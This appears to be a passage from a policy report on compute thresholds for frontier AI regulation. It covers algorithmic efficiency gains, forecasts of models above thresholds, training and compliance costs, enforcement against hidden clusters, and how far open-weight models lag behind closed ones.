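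In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of the efficiency gains in the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and removed well-known improvements, such as newer optimisers and ways of encoding word order. Most of these improvements were worth less than a factor of 2, and together they were worth less than a factor of 10. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older network, but combining the improvements in the experiment gave a 7.9-fold gain.

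The remaining gap led them to test whether efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to about 30 million parameters. In the first version of the paper, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at the smallest scale and 26 times less to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating the trend to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a factor of 725. A 2022 correction to an earlier rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text also helps more at larger scales. It makes little difference to small runs but reduces the compute needed by nearly a factor of 10 at the scale of large models in 2025.

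Gundlach and colleagues project a total efficiency gain of about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 3.5-fold a year, when the compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of that gain, measured in logarithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a gain of about 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout. The text of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives an even smaller gain at 10^18 FLOP, about 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a decade. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so a small developer who had already switched gained much less afterwards.

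The projections for large models are uncertain because the experiments stopped at roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the trends may not hold for runs many thousands of times bigger. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to a far larger and more carefully filtered collection from the whole web. Because loss is not comparable between different texts, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data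 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7.

The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The 155-fold figure gives the same rate, but largely by coincidence, since one study leaves out data and the other starts after the transformer arrived. Patel and Han's result is the better guide to what a small developer has gained recently, because it uses current designs and measures abilities instead of loss.

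### Why the size of the run matters

Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method used C operations to reach a result and a new method needs only C / f(C), the gain is f(C). A scale-independent improvement has the same gain at every value of C, while the gain from a scale-dependent one grows with C, so developers with larger compute budgets benefit more from the same published idea.

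If efficiency gains are larger in larger training runs, a threshold lowered by the gains measured in the largest runs will be too low after the first step down, and the error will compound every year. In an invented example, the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and is meant to track X, the capability that a run of that size can produce at the start. In the first year, a new method cuts the compute needed at that size by a factor of 6, so X now takes 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. In the second year, another method gives a sixfold gain at 10^26 FLOP but only a threefold gain in the smaller runs that now suffice for X, so X takes 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who divided by 6 twice, because the leading companies reported sixfold gains twice, would set the threshold at 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, half of what X requires.

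A threshold that falls too fast errs on the side of caution, because it still covers models that can do X. But it also imposes duties on developers whose models cannot do X, and these are the smaller developers, who have benefited least from the new methods.

The size of the error is unclear, because not every improvement favours large runs. Patel and Han suspect that filtering data carefully helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. By contrast, Forethought cites studies in which mixtures of experts gain more at larger scale, with gains of a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in another. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. All of this concerns pre-training, and there is no comparable experiment for reasoning training, which has probably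 produced the biggest recent improvement in what models can do. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably also works better at scale, because a model must succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes.

The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant, at an assumed factor of 2, when measured against ordinary transformers. A law requiring a regulator to lower the threshold "in line with algorithmic progress" would therefore need to specify a reference method and a size of training run.

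The companies could supply a better figure by measuring gains at a constant training scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows the difference this makes with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the correction to be small when companies measure progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data. For a regulator, the natural scale for the comparison would be the current threshold.

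### Where the threshold would be after two years

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls for two years at one of the rates above. To convert the results into hardware, suppose also that an accelerator (a chip made for AI work) sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. It would then perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year.

| Yearly fall | Evidence for the rate | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Accelerator-years | Accelerators for a one-month run |
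|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Experiments at 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2,200 | 26,000 |
| 3-fold | Fit to models from 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 880 | 11,000 |
| 6-fold | Combined benchmarks | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | 2,600 |
| 16-fold | Catch-up, median | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31 | 370 |
| 60-fold | Catch-up, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.2 | 26 |

At 3-fold a year, the threshold after two years is close to the European one, and a developer would still need a large data centre to cross it in a month. At 6-fold, it is within reach of a well-funded startup. At 60-fold, anyone with three or four servers could cross it in a month, and someone with two accelerators could in little more than a year. The choice of rate therefore matters much more at the top of the range, since going from 6-fold to 60-fold lowers the two-year threshold by a factor of 100, compared with 2.5 for going from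 1.9-fold to 3-fold.

Each year, the regulator could find the model that reached the capability of concern with the least compute and set the threshold just below that amount, rather than forecast a rate in advance. The threshold would always be somewhat late, and this approach would need reliable compute figures, which developers often do not publish.

### How small a run a government can find

How low a threshold can go in practice depends on what the law requires. If a developer must file reports about a model it sells, the regulator can see the product and ask for the training records, whatever the size of the cluster. A ban on training is much harder to enforce because the government has to find runs that somebody wants to hide. Barnett makes the same distinction in *The Closing Window*, writing that comprehensive monitoring of training may have little bearing on regulatory systems that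 rely on legal liability or company reports.

The lowest enforceable threshold for a ban is roughly the number of operations the largest unmonitored cluster can perform before anyone discovers it. If a government can find every cluster of more than 100 accelerators, a hidden cluster of 100 could still perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in a year. Enforcing a ban below that level would depend on luck or informants. A threshold that starts at 10^26 and falls 1.9-fold a year would reach that level in almost seven years. It would take four years at 3-fold a year, two and a half at 6-fold and thirteen months at 60-fold.

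Distributed training would increase the compute a developer could use without being monitored. If a developer could link ten unmonitored clusters over the internet without losing much efficiency, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Barnett considers several ways a government could respond. It could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or monitor smaller clusters, which would mean inspecting many more owners. It could also ask internet providers to watch for traffic between linked clusters, though a competent developer might disguise it, or leave the search to intelligence agencies.

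At present the task looks manageable because a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett worries more about the absolute amount of computing power outside them than about its share of the total. That amount is growing, and it includes smuggled chips and military sites that states may refuse to open to rivals. The paper recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from cloud companies. It also suggests chips that must prove their location to work. Both measures would lower the floor without requiring anyone to stop training today.

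The argument for catching dangerous models during training is that they are far harder to control afterward. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and no one has found a way to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. Barnett considers continued progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, and advises governments to act early because they will have no reliable sign of when it is too late for monitoring.

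How urgent this is depends on the rate. If training efficiency on unmonitored clusters improves only about 2-fold a year, because the best new methods need large runs, governments have several more years than Barnett's range of rates implies. But the catch-up estimates, unlike experiments with isolated small models, include gains from distillation, where a small developer trains on the outputs of a leading model. A ban that stopped leading models from improving would also leave followers without better models to distill.

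### Limits in proposed international agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft on which Barnett builds, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. With the accelerator assumed above, such a run takes about 80 accelerator-years, so inspectors would need to be able to detect 80 chips running for a year or about 950 running for a month. After two years, if the limit had to fall 3-fold a year to keep the same capability out of reach, it would equal about nine accelerator-years. If it had to fall 60-fold a year, it would equal eight days on a single chip.

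For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. According to Forethought, the draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, and acknowledges that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for the ban. If most improvements help only in ever larger runs, a limit on run size already slows progress, and the limit can stay in place longer before developers reach dangerous capabilities with runs below it. If the compute needed fell a steady 3-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^26 FLOP runs in about four years. At 1.9-fold a year, that would take about seven years.

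*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the slower rate would last. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Under a lasting limit on compute, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work better for small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past experiments cannot show how much they would find. A legal threshold with heavy duties would create a weaker version of this incentive, since a developer who can get the same result with compute below the threshold avoids the duties.

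Better chips add to the problem for inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year and that better training methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls nearly 4-fold a year. It concludes that a monitoring system must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand to cover more.

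*AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, about 4.6-fold a year, while slowing progress in methods. Forethought doubts that both are possible at once, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs grow. At large scale, even a badly built version of a good idea clearly beats the old method. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a clumsy first version trained at today's scale would outperform an LSTM by a wide margin.

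## Projections of how many developers each design would cover, and at what cost

How many developers a moving threshold would add or drop depends on how developers spread their compute across models. Two forecasts from spring 2025 projected the number of models above fixed thresholds, and one of them also included a threshold that moves with the largest training run. There is much less evidence on compliance costs.

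### Two forecasts of model counts

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published its forecast in April 2025, based on models released from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. It projected how much compute would go into training as investment grew, divided that compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and counted the models above each threshold. It expects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148), with more models added each year than the year before.

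A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest training run instead. It projects the size of that run from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how many models developers will release each year and assigns each one a size drawn from the historical spread of models below the largest run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models grows by 18%. Two other scenarios vary the investment, the number of models and how many of them come close to the largest run.

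| Scenario | Largest hardware cluster in 2030 | New models in 2030 above a tenth of the largest run | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 80 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe. By Epoch AI's own estimate, training all the models in that scenario in 2030 would take about 700 gigawatts of power, while most projections for all AI data centres that year are around 100. The median scenario would take about 50 gigawatts.

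Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028, and GovAI's reaches 81 at the end of that year. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures gives about 140 for the end of 2028, or 1.7 times GovAI's median. The difference is probably due partly to the methods. GovAI divides a limited amount of compute, so every large run leaves less for others, while Epoch AI projects the number of models separately and then checks whether there would be enough power and chips. Epoch AI also found that using the spread of compute from 2017 instead of 2010 could change its counts by up to a factor of 2, which is more than the gap between the two forecasts.

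Both forecasts imply that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have more work every year. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 20 new models cross 10^26 during 2026, 50 during 2027, and an average of 78 a year in 2028 and 2029. Raising the threshold once, to 10^27, would not help for long, because the first models would cross it about a year later and over 100 would be above it by 2030.

### Checking the forecasts against known models

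Epoch AI's list of publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22, though they were probably below the threshold. According to its *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. At that pace, there would be about 69 by the end of 2026 and 117 by the end of 2028. The 2028 figure is already within GovAI's range, and reaching GovAI's median of 165 would take only about three new models a month, so the forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable.

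The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to defend. In mid-2025, the list had two models above that level, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. xAI's Grok 4 is a third. Epoch AI's median scenario projected about 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. That projection could still be right, since the list stops in mid-2025 and the leading companies publish less about their training than they used to. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is also consistent with some of them being above 10^26.

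The size of the largest run is a better test, because a record-breaking run is harder to miss. At 4.6-fold a year, the largest run should have grown from Grok-3's total in February 2025 to about 2 × 10^27 a year later. But an Epoch AI overview page with data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. Although a developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it, on the public evidence the conservative scenario's figure of 10 models by 2027 looks more accurate than the median's 30.

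Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why the largest runs stopped growing in 2025. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in OpenAI's main series. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to use at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months to reach 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning training also produced similar gains for much less compute. Josh You did not expect a new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, about a year after the first models cross that level in the median scenario.

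A company's total compute can grow quickly without a matching increase in large training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that even in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Both forecasts rely on historical data from before reinforcement learning took a large share of training.

Reinforcement learning could also raise the legal count above the forecasts. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, are a single entry. Under European guidelines, a modified model counts as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This rarely happened when post-training used about 1% of the total compute, but as that share grows, one expensive base model could lead to several legally distinct models.

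### How much of the count is guesswork

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch AI includes them because they perform well and their developers own a lot of hardware.

For several others, it infers training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was known. Qwen-2.5 72B, for instance, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold. The method also becomes less reliable as training improves, because models then need less compute to reach a given score.

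Inflection-2.5 is another doubtful entry. Its developer said that training it took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI put it at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that reportedly used that much.

These errors matter most near a threshold and largely average out in a forecast of hundreds of models. A regulator with access to developers' records would avoid most of them, but they make even the present count uncertain for outsiders judging whether a threshold covers too many companies.

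### A threshold that follows the largest run

GovAI also forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. This steady count is the best quantitative argument for a rising threshold, because a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

Epoch AI's figures are lower but less reassuring. In its median scenario, 11 new models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. At the growth rate since 2010, about 11% a year, that implies six or seven in 2025. In the aggressive scenario, where many developers can afford very large runs, the 2030 figure is 56. The workload under a rising threshold therefore stays steady only if a few companies continue to dominate the largest runs.

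A threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's compute would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On the mid-2025 list, six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are above that. They come from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the developers a rising threshold is meant to cover. Some of the eight models without an estimate, all from OpenAI or Google, would probably be above it too.

But Grok-3 also shows how much a rising threshold depends on a single company. Before its release, the largest run on the list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it about ninefold, above the compute used to train GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The developers of those models would have lost their duties because a competitor used more compute, even though the models were as capable as before. A regulator could reduce this effect by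 averaging several of the largest runs or by limiting how far the threshold can rise in a year.

### What a falling threshold would add

Neither forecast covers a threshold that falls with efficiency, but Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and fell by a factor of 3 each year would be at 1.1 × 10^24 in mid-2027 and 1.2 × 10^23 in mid-2029.

In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, about ten times as many as were above 10^25. If the number rises evenly between those two levels on a logarithmic scale, about 100 were above 10^24. So even if developers had released nothing after mid-2025, about 100 models would be above the falling threshold after two years and over 300 after four. The older models would stay exempt, however, if the law applied duties only to models released after each reduction.

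New models would add many more. Epoch AI counts two models above 10^23 in 2020 and over 40 released in 2023. Its trend implies about 120 new notable models with compute estimates in 2029, and nearly all of them should exceed 10^23, since Epoch AI expects 10^26 to be an average total by 2030. But such models made up only about a quarter of the known models above 10^23 in 2025. Multiplying by four gives nearly 500 new models a year above the falling threshold in 2029, compared with the 14 to 16 a year that GovAI projects for a threshold at a tenth of the largest run. The estimate of 500 could easily be off by a factor of 2 either way.

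Epoch AI does not systematically track models below 10^23 FLOP. It finds large models through leaderboards, download counts and the releases of well-known laboratories, all of which can miss a specialised or private model. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would fall below 10^23 in about 20 months. A legislator who chose a fast-falling threshold would therefore not know how many developers it covered until they began to report.

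A falling threshold would also add many European developers to a law that at first applied mostly to American and Chinese companies. Mistral, with two models, is the only European Union company on the mid-2025 list. At a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI counts 45 models from the Union and 41 from the United Kingdom.

### From models to companies

The forecasts count models, but the duties apply to companies, and most companies on the list have more than one model. Twelve developers trained the 33 models above 10^25, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of them. At the same ratio of models to developers, GovAI's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean about 60 developers, and its forecast of 81 models above 10^26 would mean about 30.

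These are probably overestimates, because the leading companies may release models more often without any new developer joining them, and some developers stop competing. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. Until someone does that, claims that a fixed threshold will soon cover hundreds of companies have little support. A forecast of hundreds of models for 2030 is defensible, but those could come from a few dozen companies.

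The number of companies with the full set of duties is smaller still where a law adds a revenue floor, as SB 53 does, and this number matters most to a legislature worried about start-ups. The list also includes the Saudi oil producer Aramco, whose Metabrain model used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What a run costs at each line

The price of a training run determines who can cross a threshold and how heavy the duties are relative to that price. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an Nvidia H100, including its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000, and assumes that hardware loses 36% of its value a year. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 would take about 79 years to perform 10^24 operations. The table combines these figures. The last column is for a developer who must buy all the hardware for a 100-day run, about the length Epoch AI reports for recent large runs.

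| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss in value of the hardware during the run | Purchase price of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $0.7–1.4 million | $7–14 million |
| 10^25 | $7–14 million | $70–140 million |
| 10^26 | $70–140 million | $0.7–1.4 billion |

The middle column is the fairer measure of a run's cost, because the developer can reuse the chips or rent them by the hour. Its low end matches Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates. It also fits one known case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At $30 million, that would be about $8 million per 10^25 operations.

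These figures exclude electricity, staff, data and experiments. If most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments, as at OpenAI in 2024, the full compute bill for a model is more than twice the cost of its final run. This helps reconcile the table with a finding in an early version of SB 53 that the 10^26 threshold captured only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis, shows the amendments that dropped this finding and added a revenue floor to protect smaller start-ups.

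The finding would not have stayed true for long anyway. Epoch AI expects chips to deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run would fall by nearly a quarter annually, reaching about $19 million to $38 million after five years.

### What the duties cost

There is little direct evidence on compliance costs. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 again in September 2025, shortly before it became law. They list developers' duties in detail but give no dollar estimate of the cost of compliance. The analysis also prints letters from Anthropic and three trade associations, which contain no estimate either.

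Anthropic, which the law would regulate, wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This is believable for Anthropic, which published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models before any law required them, so its additional cost should be small. Its cost is a poor guide to a newcomer's, because a newcomer would have to hire people to write a safety framework, test for catastrophic risks and set up incident reporting.

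Much of the compliance work costs about the same whether a company trains one model or ten, and a large company can spread that cost over far more revenue. This is the basis for the claim that such laws favour incumbents, a charge that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has made against Anthropic. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado argues that too broad a definition imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and makes the rules less focused on the few models that do. Maldonado does not estimate the size of the tax.

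The trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that SB 53 let smaller developers off too easily, since a small company could also build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and said the bill would impose significant costs on responsible companies. They also called the maximum penalty of $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. If large companies expected the law to protect them from competition, it is odd that business groups wanted it to cover more of those companies' small rivals, though the groups may also have hoped to make the bill harder to pass.

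SB 53 requires very little of frontier developers with lower revenue. They must publish a contact channel, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. They can put all this in the model documentation that most developers publish anyway. They must also report serious safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The legislature removed a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030, which would probably have been the most expensive duty.

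The usual reply to the incumbency argument is that transparency duties are cheap next to a training run. Whether this is true depends on which way the threshold moves. The table assumes, for illustration, that the full duties cost each developer $1 million a year. It uses the earlier example, in which methods improve 3-fold a year and the largest run grows 4-fold, and adds a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in chips.

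| Threshold | Level (FLOP) | Cost of a run at that level | $1 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules at the start | 10^26 | $70–140 million | 0.7–1.4% |
| Falling, after three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.2–2.4 million | 42–85% |
| Fixed, after three years | 10^26 | $32–64 million | 1.6–3.1% |
| Rising, after three years | 6.4 × 10^27 | $2.0–4.1 billion | 0.02–0.05% |

Under a fixed threshold, the duties would take more than seven years to reach a tenth of the price of a training run, even at the low estimate of training costs. Under a rising threshold, they would never become noticeable. Under a falling threshold, they would soon cost almost as much as the training, at least for a developer just above the threshold who trains one model a year. If the duties actually cost $100,000, they would be 4 to 8% of that developer's training cost, which a start-up could bear. A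 legislator would therefore learn more about whether a falling threshold is affordable from an actual estimate of compliance costs than from a better forecast of model counts.

The purpose of lowering the threshold is to find out whether cheaper models have dangerous capabilities, which requires testing them. A legislator could keep costs down by asking small developers only for the basic report that SB 53 requires of those with lower revenue, but a list of languages and intended uses doesn't show whether a model has a dangerous capability. If developers can't afford the tests, a government could pay for them, but with nearly 500 new models a year it would need a much larger testing programme than a rising threshold requires.

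## Observed models and incidents below the line

A rising threshold spares a regulator most of that testing, which makes sense only if the largest training runs produce the models most worth testing. Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December 2026 are the best evidence so far that they may not. Kaplan and McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that many took "considerably less".

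### Applying the rules to Claude

The largest publicly known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at the largest run would exempt every model in Kaplan's statement by a factor of at least five. Yet the most capable publicly available model on 3 December came from Anthropic, not xAI. It was Claude Fable 5.2, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

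A threshold at a tenth of the largest run does better. It would now be 5 × 10^25, half the Californian figure, and would cover any Claude model between the two figures. So the disclosure counts at least as much against a fixed threshold of 10^26 as against this milder rising rule. But one much larger run would remove the rule's advantage, as in the Grok-3 example. Nesov, commenting on backslashN's thread, guesses that the model whose pre-training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26, and all the models in Kaplan's statement would lose their coverage at once.

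Anthropic did not give a total for each model, so outsiders can only guess which ones are above 10^26. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it, and Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above. These guesses deserve caution because Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 and, after the disclosure, used a figure about a quarter as large.

The figures include post-training, but other accounting choices can also move a model across the line. Chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, by a factor of 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Nesov. A developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore report several times as many operations on the same hardware in the same time.

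A model's training compute also depends on whether the training of earlier versions is counted. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then releases three updates, each trained from the last with a further 2 × 10^25. The third update's total is 1.2 × 10^26 if the developer counts everything that went into it, but only 2 × 10^25 if the developer counts just the latest stage. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pre-training from earlier models in this way.

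For backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another commenter infers that a secret training project would be easier than planners had assumed, so an agreed pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. In Nesov's example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods introduced since then make each operation as useful as three were before, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That is reassuring to someone searching for hidden data centres, but less so to a legislator with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would then be right at the threshold.

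The disclosed data also suggest that pre-training has become a poorer guide to capability. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. A threshold that counts both stages avoids that incentive but still gives operations in both stages equal weight.

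### How quickly open-weight models follow

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the public release of the first closed model that scored as well and the release of the open-weight model's parameters. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No open-weight model has improved on it since, so by 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

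Other measurements cover different skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests hacking ability, as does one of the studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have non-public questions.

| Source | Test | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
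| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Leading models | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Leading models | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

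The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to the public ones, so three months probably underestimates the lag in general ability. The choice of index also matters. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on a different index from the one Raschka used, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

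The gap in cybersecurity seems to be narrowing, since AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Part of the remaining gap may be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the parameters, which is the kind of precaution a safety law would require. The reduction may not last, because anyone with the parameters and enough hardware can train the model further.

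### What the open models took to train

The developers of two older models published enough to work out their training compute. Meta put Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. That is about a thirtieth of the Californian threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek then added reinforcement learning to this base model to produce DeepSeek-R1, which by Raschka's measure was only 130 days behind the best closed model when it came out.

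The current leaders have published less. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are used for each token. To pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP through pre-training alone, Ergo would need about 300 trillion tokens, an implausible amount of text. It would need 30 trillion to pass 10^25. Ergo is well below California's threshold unless Amazon used far more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

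K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Assuming K3 uses 5% of them on each token, as Ergo does, and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement learning than K3, but the total would reach 10^26 FLOP only if that took three times as much compute as the pre-training.

The best open-weight models are probably below the Californian threshold, though the larger ones may be above the European one. Critics of a falling threshold worry mainly about start-ups, which a revenue floor could exempt while still covering Amazon. If training Ergo took less than 10^26 FLOP, the Californian law leaves out a near-frontier model from one of the world's largest companies.

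### How long a rising threshold leaves to prepare

If open-weight models are already below a rising threshold when they acquire a capability, the time society has to prepare equals their lag behind the frontier. That lag is three or four months for general ability and six or seven for hacking, or perhaps ten if the private benchmarks are the better guide. For comparison, California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

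The period could be somewhat longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If a leading company had to report a dangerous capability when its staff first found it, rather than at release, the government would gain those extra weeks or months. This supports duties that start during training, whether the threshold rises or falls.

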